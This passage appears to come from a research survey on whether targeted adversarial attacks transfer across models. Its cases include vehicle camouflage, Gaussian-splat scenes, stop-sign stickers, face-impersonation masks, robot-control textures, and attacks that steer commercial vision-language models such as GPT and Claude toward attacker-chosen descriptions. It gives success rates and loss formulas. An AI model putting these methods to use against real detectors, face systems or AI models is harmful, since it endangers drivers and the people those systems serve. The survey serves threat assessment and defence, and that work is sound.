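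Making an object disappear from a detector's output should transfer more like an untargeted error than like a chosen label. One could call disappearance targeted, since the attacker wants the detector to report nothing and not just make any mistake. But the attacker doesn't have to supply evidence for another class, and the road around a car already gives the detector some evidence for an empty scene.

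Lou and colleagues compared several camouflages, including FCA, a full-body camouflage from 2022, and ACTIVE, from 2023. They used 4,320 driving-simulator pictures of a car in different weather and from different distances and angles. The table gives average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. The third column averages the results for five detectors that weren't used to craft the camouflage, and the last two are for DINO and GLIP, two large general-purpose vision models.

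| Camouflage | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Five unseen detectors | DINO | GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| FCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.27 | – | – |
| R-PGA | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

(The paper's two results tables attribute different figures to ACTIVE, so ACTIVE's last two cells are empty.) R-PGA hides the car almost as well from the five unseen detectors as from its surrogate. DINO and GLIP still detect the car most of the time, so success against older detectors is weak evidence of success against the strongest ones.

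Part of R-PGA's advantage may come from how it treats difficult views. Lou and colleagues noticed that three earlier attacks failed from much the same angles. Averaging over views, as EOT does, can leave such angles unsolved because the easy ones keep the average loss low. R-PGA keeps a running score s_i of the loss in each condition i, such as one combination of angle, distance and lighting, and samples that condition with a probability proportional to exp(s_i/τ), where τ is a constant. This approximates minimising

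τ · log(sum over i of exp(L_i/τ))

which is a smooth version of the largest loss, so the attack concentrates on the conditions where the detector still sees the car.

Self-driving cars usually have several cameras, and many systems merge the images into one overhead map of features before they look for vehicles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attack this map. They simulate each scene with and without the camouflaged car, then adjust the camouflage to make the two maps match in the area around the car. Formally, this loss has a target, which is the same scene without the car. On the surrogate, it reduced average precision from 0.618 to 0.191, while a loss that lowers the detector's final scores reduced it only to 0.564.

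Lyu and colleagues also printed the camouflage and stuck it to a full-size Audi. They measured how often detectors that had found the car in ordinary paint missed it in camouflage. The rate was 49.6% on the surrogate and averaged 51.2% on three unseen detectors (47.0%, 64.4% and 42.1%). Disappearance therefore transferred with no loss on average, though the detectors still found the car about half the time. The recordings with and without camouflage were separate, with 150 samples each, so other differences between them may have affected the rates. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also reports good transfer, with average precision falling by at least 47.1% on unseen detectors.

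None of these tests measures whether an attack can make an unseen detector label the car as a chosen wrong class. TT3D's zero-shot detection test came closer, but the researchers gave the detector the label to look for.

### Scenes made of Gaussian splats

Some recent attacks on detectors replace the mesh with Gaussian splats, which are soft, coloured ellipsoids. A scene consists of a very large number of them. The density of a splat with centre μ falls off with distance as

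exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ sets its size, shape and orientation. To draw a pixel, the renderer takes the splats along the line of sight, nearest first, and blends their colours:

pixel colour = sum over j of c_j · α_j · (1 − α_1) · … · (1 − α_(j−1))

Here c_j is the colour of splat j and α_j is its opacity at that pixel. The renderer is differentiable, so software can use its gradients to fit the splats to photographs, and an attacker can use the same gradients to alter the splats.

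The colour c_j usually depends on the viewing direction. A typical scene stores 27 numbers for each splat's colour, nine each for red, green and blue, which weight smooth functions called spherical harmonics. These functions are meant to reproduce reflections, but they also let an object look like one thing from above and another from behind. An attack on a splat scene can therefore avoid a major difficulty of targeting physical objects, where one surface has to produce the target label in every view. R-PGA also uses splats, but Lou and colleagues gave each one a surface colour that doesn't change with the viewpoint, because otherwise the attack produced different textures for different angles.

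*3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks. CLOAK makes a car look normal from 110 angles, like a road surface from 80 overhead angles and like a stop sign from 20 angles behind it. It only alters the training pictures and doesn't use a detector. DAGGER follows the gradients of a known detector, Faster R-CNN, to change the splats' colours until the detector returns a chosen label. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends CLOAK's approach to published scene files. The attacker renders some views of the scene, has an image generator repaint the object in them, and refits the splats while keeping the other views unchanged.

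| Attack | What the attacker chooses | Detector used in crafting | Detectors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOAK | appearance from certain angles | none | YOLOv8 | car missed in 78 of 80 overhead views |
| DAGGER | label | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | examples of chosen labels |
| ComplicitSplat | appearance from certain angles | none | six | object missed or mislabelled in 40% to 65% of views |

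Only DAGGER is clearly designed to force a chosen label. In one example, it took 11 steps to make Faster R-CNN label a car "person" with more than 70% confidence. Hull and colleagues didn't report a success rate over many attempts or test the altered scenes on another detector.

CLOAK's result does come from an unseen detector, YOLOv8, but Hull and colleagues don't report how often it finds an unaltered car from overhead. YOLOv8 found the car in only 80 of the 110 normal views, and in the overhead test of *ComplicitSplat*, six detectors found the unaltered car in only 52.8% of views on average. Some of CLOAK's 78 misses would therefore probably have happened without the attack.

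*ComplicitSplat* avoids this problem by counting only views in which the detector had found the original object. Repainting a car as grass succeeded in 65.4% of these views, and repainting it as road succeeded in 50.7%. For a stop sign, the rates were 58.6% when it was repainted as a clock and 40.3% when it was repainted as a football. These are untargeted success rates, even though the attacker chose the appearance, because an attack on the stop sign succeeded if the detector missed the sign or gave it any wrong label.

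If the detector did return "clock", it would be right about the picture, because the image generator had drawn a clock. The deceptive part is the scene file, which looks normal from most angles and may end up in a simulator used to train or test robots. Hull and colleagues leave physical objects to future work.

Untargeted attacks don't transfer easily to every kind of model, either. In *AdvSplat*, Qiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to ruin the output of networks that build a splat scene directly from a few photographs. They call transfer between these networks "almost impossible" because the networks' features differ so much, and query the victim model instead.

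### What counts as a chosen caption?

A vision-language model can describe a picture in countless ways, so attackers usually choose a second picture as the target instead of a label from a list. The attack succeeds if the victim model describes the altered picture roughly as it describes the target.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest transfer rates among the recent attacks discussed here. The researchers paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target photographs and changed each pixel value in the first set by at most 16 levels. The victim model then described each altered photograph and its target in up to 25 words, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success, meaning roughly that both descriptions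 had the same main subject. The table gives the results for commercial models tested in August 2026, along with those of the better of two earlier attacks on each model.

| Victim model | Better earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

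These rates are too high to be chance matches. In a test on six slightly older commercial models, with the same pairs of photographs and the same judge, Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0%, while two of the weakest earlier attacks averaged 0.1% and 0.6%. The weak attacks would have scored higher if unrelated photographs often received similar descriptions.

Other recent work also finds that commercial models are vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for a single pattern that steers many pictures towards the same target.

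### Why a meaning may transfer better than a class

Most vision-language models use an image encoder to turn a picture into lists of numbers, which then go to a language model. Many use CLIP or a similar encoder. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar numbers, so pictures with similar meanings also get similar numbers. An attacker can download such encoders and use them as surrogates.

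Jia and colleagues use five surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. For each one, the attack makes the altered picture's features resemble the target picture's features. The main part of the loss is

1 − cos(z(x'), z(x_target))

where z is the encoder's summary of the whole picture. A second part matches smaller regions, so that a patch of fur in the target, for example, has a counterpart in the altered picture. As with image classifiers, varied inputs also matter. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, removing random changes in brightness and colour lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%, and removing the matching of regions lowered it to 69.2%.

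A chosen meaning might transfer better than a chosen class for two plausible reasons. First, the victim's encoder may organise pictures much as the surrogates do, because developers train these encoders on similar collections of pictures and captions. Second, more outputs count as a success. If the target picture shows a dog on a beach, "a puppy by the sea" would probably be close enough, but labelling the printed turtle "revolver" counted as a miss because the target was "rifle".

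The evidence for shared encoders is indirect, since companies don't disclose their models' encoders. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases on six open models and 75.0% on six commercial ones. One of the open models, InternVL3-78B, comes from the same family as a surrogate, but its rate of 87.1% was only slightly above the 82.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose family supplied no surrogate. If encoders share features, they seem to share them well beyond a single family. Jia and colleagues also prove that matching corresponding regions helps on the victim model, but the proof assumes much of what needs explaining, namely that improving those matches on the surrogate moves the victim towards the target.

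Zini and colleagues had direct access to the victim's encoder, but still reached their target descriptions in fewer than half of cases on every model. They attacked different models with a different method and judge, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a targeted success rate for captions depends on the set-up.

A chosen error also remains harder to force than any error. On Claude 3.5, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a fooling rate of 67% and a targeted success rate of 26%, compared with 52% and 7% for an earlier method. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective on commercial models because they differ more from the surrogates. It therefore combines several surrogates with varied inputs. Jia and colleagues report only targeted success, so their results don't show how large the gap between the two rates is on newer models.

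A successful targeted attack typically gets the main subject across but not the details, so the attacker doesn't control the wording. The average similarity score on the five models from August 2026 was 0.54, barely above the threshold for success. A test that required a particular sentence would be much harder to pass.

All of these attacks change image files that go directly to the victim model without passing through a camera. The nearest comparison for 3D objects is TT3D's captioning test, but it used BLIP, a much older model, and checked the captions for the target label instead of comparing whole descriptions.

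### A failed task or a prescribed movement?

A robot-control model receives camera pictures and an instruction, such as to put a bowl on a plate, and returns numbers that tell the robot arm how to move next. Even a simple task takes hundreds of steps. In *Tex3D*, Chen and colleagues alter the texture of the object that the robot handles, with two different objectives. Let a_t be the model's action at step t with the altered object, a*_t its action with the original object and b_t the action the attacker wants:

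Untargeted: maximise the sum over t of w_t · |a_t − a*_t|

Targeted: minimise the sum over t of w_t · |a_t − b_t|

The weight w_t is larger when the camera image is changing quickly or abruptly, which tends to happen at critical moments such as the start of a grasp. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses actions that steer the gripper towards a different place.

Chen and colleagues attacked four models directly in simulation. The table shows the results averaged over four groups of tasks. The last column gives the average distance between the model's actions and the prescribed ones under the targeted attack.

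| Model | Failures, no attack | Failures, untargeted | Failures, targeted | Distance to prescribed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 0.024 |
| π0 | 4.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% | 0.031 |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 0.037 |

The targeted attack caused more failures than the untargeted one for every model and every group of tasks. Both columns count failed tasks, whether or not the gripper made the prescribed movement, so they don't show that a prescribed movement is easier to achieve than a failure. The targeted attack may cause more failures because it steers the gripper steadily towards the wrong place, whereas large deviations in changing directions can partly cancel out.

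The distances between the models' actions under attack and the prescribed actions are a better measure of control, and they are small. But Chen and colleagues don't report these distances without the attack, so it's unclear how much closer the attack brought the actions. Small errors can also add up over hundreds of steps. The main results don't include the share of runs in which the gripper reached the attacker's chosen place, which would be easier to interpret.

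The same problem affects the transfer test, which measures only failed tasks. The next table averages its results over the four groups of tasks.

| Texture crafted on | Tested on | Failures, no attack | Failures, altered texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 67% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | 24% | 74% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 3% | 55% |
| π0.5 | π0 | 5% | 61% |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 5% | 40% |
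| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 3% | 32% |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 24% | 52% |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 43% |

For single groups of tasks, the failure rates range from 28% to 76%. Transfer is strongest between related models, as with image classifiers. The rates for OpenVLA are higher partly because it often fails without any attack. On OpenVLA's longest tasks, a texture crafted on π0 raised the failure rate only from 45.4% to 61.5%.

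The main paper doesn't specify whether these textures came from the untargeted or the targeted objective. In either case, the test can't show whether a movement the attacker chose transfers, because it counts a robot that drops the object the same as one that carries it to the attacker's chosen place.

A prescribed movement is probably much harder to transfer than a failure because the attack has to control every stage of the task, while disrupting one stage can be enough to cause a failure. Suppose a task has ten stages that succeed or fail independently. A texture that disrupts each stage 10% of the time makes the whole task fail in 65% of runs, but one that controls each stage 90% of the time produces the prescribed movement in only 35%. Real stages aren't independent, and a robot may recover from an error or drift further from its path.

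Chen and colleagues also tested 3D-printed objects with a real robot arm, running each task 100 times. When they varied the objects' positions, about 67% of the attempts failed, compared with 41% to 51% for a flat adversarial patch. These trials again did not measure whether the arm reached a place the attacker chose.

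## Is a chosen error really the greater threat?

The argument that targeted attacks are more dangerous is that they let the attacker control what a system does. A wrong label matters because the system acts on it, so an attacker who picks the label also picks the action, such as opening a door or braking a car. An untargeted attacker has to accept the nearest wrong label, which may have no effect on what the system does.

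### Evading recognition or passing for someone else

Face recognition is the clearest example, because the two goals suit different attackers. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, call them dodging and impersonation. A dodging attacker wants the system to mistake them for anyone else, perhaps to get past a surveillance camera, while an impersonator wants to be mistaken for one particular person, perhaps to unlock that person's phone. Dodging should need smaller changes to the face, but it doesn't help with a locked phone, which already rejects the attacker.

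Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a camera. They tested the frames on two versions of an existing face network, adapted to recognise 10 and 143 people. The three wearers avoided being recognised as themselves at least 80% of the time. When they tried to impersonate randomly chosen people, one succeeded 87.87% of the time, another 88% and the third only 16.13%. The researchers knew both networks' weights, but they also report impersonating people on a commercial system without knowing its internals.

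The face meshes that Yang and colleagues printed are much better evidence of transfer. Before printing any, they tested impersonation in simulation on 400 pairs of people. The table gives success rates for attacks that covered the eyes and nose and were crafted on one face network, ArcFace.

| What the attack changes | MobileFace | CosFace | ResNet-50 | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat patch | 87.8% | 73.8% | 79.0% | 36.3% |
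| Mesh vertices and their colours | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| Numbers in a statistical face model | 95.0% | 82.0% | 93.8% | 87.0% |

None of these four systems was used to craft the attacks, yet a chosen identity transferred far more often than a chosen ImageNet label did in early tests. This is partly because the mask resembles the chosen person. In a separate comparison, the average success rate on unseen systems was 43% when the search started from the attacker's own face and 81% when it started from the chosen person's.

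The printed meshes also worked on real devices, though less reliably. Across two phones and two access control systems, they succeeded for 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 pairs of people, or 39 of 80 in all. Yang and colleagues focused on impersonation because they considered it harder and more practical than dodging. They report no dodging rates for these devices, so the results don't show how much easier dodging would have been.

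### Stop signs and speed limits

Altered road signs are the other standard example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used posters and graffiti-like stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A car that acted on this label might drive through a junction without stopping.

They photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and also tested stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug. They built both road-sign classifiers themselves and used Inception-v3 for the household objects. Every attack was targeted, but they list the labels for each photograph, so we can score the same attacks both by whether they produced the chosen class and by whether they caused any error.

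| Object and alteration | Target class | Target label | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Right-turn sign, poster | Stop | 73% | 100% |
| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 67% | 73% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers, second classifier | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87% |
| Microwave, sticker | Phone | 90% | 90% |
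| Coffee mug, sticker | Cash machine | 71% | 100% |

The gap is modest, as expected when the attacker can inspect the model. It widened when Eykholt and colleagues cropped the photographs of the abstract stickers less carefully. The first classifier then gave the target label in 70% of cases and made an error of any kind in 90%. For the second classifier, the rates were 60% and 100%. They reported both rates because any failure to read the sign correctly "is still a safety risk".

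Eykholt and colleagues didn't test unseen models and called black-box performance an open question. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) soon took up that question in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the altered signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

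Lu and colleagues suggest that the original test made the attack too easy because the classifiers received pictures cropped closely around the sign, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and the box it draws rarely fits exactly, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack fooled the YOLO detector.

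### What would an attacker settle for?

Many attackers don't need a particular wrong label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes several realistic attackers who would accept any error. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match only needs the copyright filter to miss it. People banned from a building need the entrance cameras not to recognise them. A spammer wants a message to get through, and since a spam filter has only two labels, any error on that message gives the label the spammer wants.

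A few of their examples require a specific outcome, such as unlocking a stolen phone or making a voice assistant place an order. Others fall in between. If a door opens for any of 500 listed employees, an intruder only needs to be mistaken for one of them, which is much easier than impersonating one person chosen in advance.

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that attackers would use adversarial patterns when simpler methods work. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model from every angle. They expect an intruder facing a human guard to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to printed glasses, because the disguise also fools the guard. Yang and colleagues' face meshes are already partly such a disguise.

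An attacker can also force a chosen error by simple means, such as covering a stop sign with a picture of another sign. But with an adversarial pattern, people still see a stop sign and may not realise that anyone has tampered with it. Sharif and colleagues value this secrecy, partly because the wearer of the glasses can blame a failure on chance. Gilmer and colleagues, however, could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could detect. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) similarly note in *Adversarial Examples* that researchers had sometimes exaggerated the security consequences.

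The attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe as already happening fit their argument, because they make obvious changes and aim only at evasion. Video pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and spammers put their text into images designed to get past filters.

Two attacks reported in 2026 also involve errors other than a chosen label. In August, Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) described a patterned wrap that kept Flock's cameras from recognising a vehicle. Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) covers what appears to be the same car and attributes the claim to the project's creator, so it is a demonstration without a measured success rate. In September, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research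 finds* (2026) reported that plain black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, which can cause a car to crash even if it labels the obstacle correctly.

Official guidance from NIST covers both goals under its category of evasion.

### Tests on commercial cars

If attacks rarely transfer to real products, the risk is lower whatever the attacker's goal. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested transfer to four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and crafted each on two surrogate models. They then drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs.

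Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The attack failed in 28 of them, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, where the attack worked on all three runs.

Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three still acted as though the sign were there. An attacker who wants such a car to see a false sign therefore needs to succeed only once, while one who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because the car will remember the sign after a single correct reading.

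Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability p. The chances of success over the whole approach are

Hiding a real sign: pⁿ

Showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each succeeds in 12% of approaches, while a false sign that works 10% of the time on each succeeds in 88%. The real difference would be smaller because successive camera frames look alike, so their outcomes aren't independent. Even so, Wang and colleagues calculate that the difference can exceed 93 percentage points. They also find that some published hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the usual measures fall to 6.6% or less once memory is included, even with white-box access.

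Memory makes it easier to create a false sign than to hide a real one. This reverses the usual order of difficulty, since a false sign is a chosen outcome and hiding a sign is closer to an untargeted error. Memory would help less with a stop sign altered to look like a speed limit sign, because the car could read the sign correctly in one frame and remember that reading too. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the advantage for false signs comes from their model, not from driving tests.

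Sign memory can't be the whole reason for the low success rate. The one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks, while the car that twice failed to detect a stop sign had it. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' detectors probably mattered too.

### Comparing the expected harm

Whether a chosen error is worse depends on the cost of each possible error as well as its probability. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier framework that assigns a cost to every label, though they treat errors as simply present or absent for simplicity. With costs included, the expected harm of one attempt is

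Untargeted: q_u · c_u

Targeted: q_t · c_t + q_m · c_m

Here q_u is the untargeted success rate and c_u is the average cost of the errors it causes. For the targeted attack, q_t is the targeted success rate, c_t is the cost of the chosen error, q_m is the share of attempts that cause some other error and c_m is the average cost of those errors. The two attacks do equal harm when

q_t = (q_u · c_u − q_m · c_m) / c_t

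Suppose the cup from the four-class example is in front of a camera that logs lost property and calls the police if it detects a rifle. All numbers below are invented. Labeling the cup a coffee mug does no harm, labeling it a teapot does 10 units of harm because staff look for the wrong object, and labeling it a rifle does 100. An untargeted attack succeeds 80% of the time, and its successes produce the label "coffee mug" 90% of the time and "teapot" 10% of the time. The average harm per success is 1, so the expected harm per attempt is 0.8.

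Now suppose the object is a stop sign and the system is a car. Every wrong label causes 100 units of harm because the car doesn't stop, except "Speed Limit 45", which causes 120 because the car may also speed up. An untargeted attack with the same 80% success rate that never produces that label has an expected harm of 80.

| | Lost-property camera | Car at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an untargeted success | 1 | 100 |
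| Cost of the chosen error | 100 | 120 |
| Expected harm of the untargeted attack | 0.8 | 80 |
| Targeted success rate for equal harm, if misses cause no errors | 0.8% | 66.7% |
| Targeted success rate for equal harm, if 40% of attempts cause other errors | 0.4% | 33.3% |

For the camera, a targeted attack would be the greater threat even if it succeeded only 1.6% of the time, the average for early attacks with one ImageNet surrogate. For the car, it would need to succeed about as often as the best recent targeted attacks. If every wrong label did the same harm, choosing one would bring no advantage, and the attacker would do best to cause as many errors as possible.

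The number of attempts also matters. If untargeted attacks on the camera were 100 times as common because they are easier, their total harm would rise to 80 for every targeted attempt. A targeted attack would then need an 80% success rate to match that harm, assuming its misses were harmless. Gilmer and colleagues' point about simple methods applies most strongly here, since more people can put a bag over a sign than can design a transferable pattern.

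Targeted success rates can also understate the danger, because several labels may trigger the same action. A camera that alerts the police to any gun would react to the printed turtle whether the label was "rifle" or "revolver". A more useful measure for a security assessment would be how often an attack produces any label that triggers the harmful action.

### Can defenders rely on poor transfer?

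A low average transfer rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail on a particular product. Wang and colleagues found that the attack by Eykholt and colleagues worked every time on one car's stop-sign reader, although its published transfer rate was 18.9%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs made without access to the car's model consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Because car makers sell many copies of the same system, an attacker could borrow or rent a car, as Wang and colleagues did, to find a sign that works before using it.

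On ordinary image classifiers, the best attacks that use a single surrogate model now transfer a chosen label in most cases. A defence that depends on poor transfer may therefore not last.

Adversarial training offers better protection, at least against small changes. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks, limited to changes of 4 brightness levels, on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Eleven of the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on the ordinary model, but none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one. The gap narrowed when they allowed changes of 16 levels and gave some attacks more queries.

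All 13 attacks were untargeted. Every targeted success is also an error, so targeted attacks with the same limit should succeed no more often unless they cause more errors than any of the 13. The generator that handles many target classes provides more direct evidence. It did worse on adversarially trained networks but still produced the chosen label in more than a third of cases. An attacker who repaints a whole object isn't limited to changes of a few brightness levels, so adversarial training may protect less well against attacks on 3D objects.

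Attackers can also use defended models as surrogates. Against one of the most robust networks that Djilani and colleagues tested, the BASES attack's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones. But against an undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim model has had adversarial training therefore has to guess which kind of surrogate to use.

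Combining different models doesn't automatically improve robustness. One system in the same benchmark combined an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. It ranked second against white-box attacks, but several black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary model was the weak point, because it resembles the surrogates attackers normally use.

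A system could instead compare its models' answers and refuse to act when they differ. This should catch many untargeted errors, since different networks often give different wrong labels. It should also stop a targeted attack that fools only one model. But an attack that forces the same chosen label on every model would pass, and attacks crafted on several surrogates are designed to do this. The check could therefore make successful attacks rarer but increase the share that are targeted. Djilani and colleagues did not test such a check.

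Filtering the input works mainly against attackers who don't expect it. Djilani and colleagues cite research in which unexpected preprocessing made black-box attacks seven times less effective, but attacks designed for the preprocessing easily overcame it. Broad patterns on physical objects may not need redesigning, because blurring and compression barely reduced the robot failures caused by Tex3D. For point clouds, Zhang and colleagues report that their stretching and skewing method improves untargeted transfer against defended models. None of these results measures how filtering affects attacks that aim for a chosen label.

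Secrecy may also help, depending on what the defender hides. *FACESEC*, a study of dodging and impersonation on five face recognition systems, found that knowing a model's architecture helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing its training data. Researchers disagree about how long an architecture can stay secret. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's system and obtain a close copy of its model, while Wang and colleagues say there is no generally effective way to do this for commercial sign readers.
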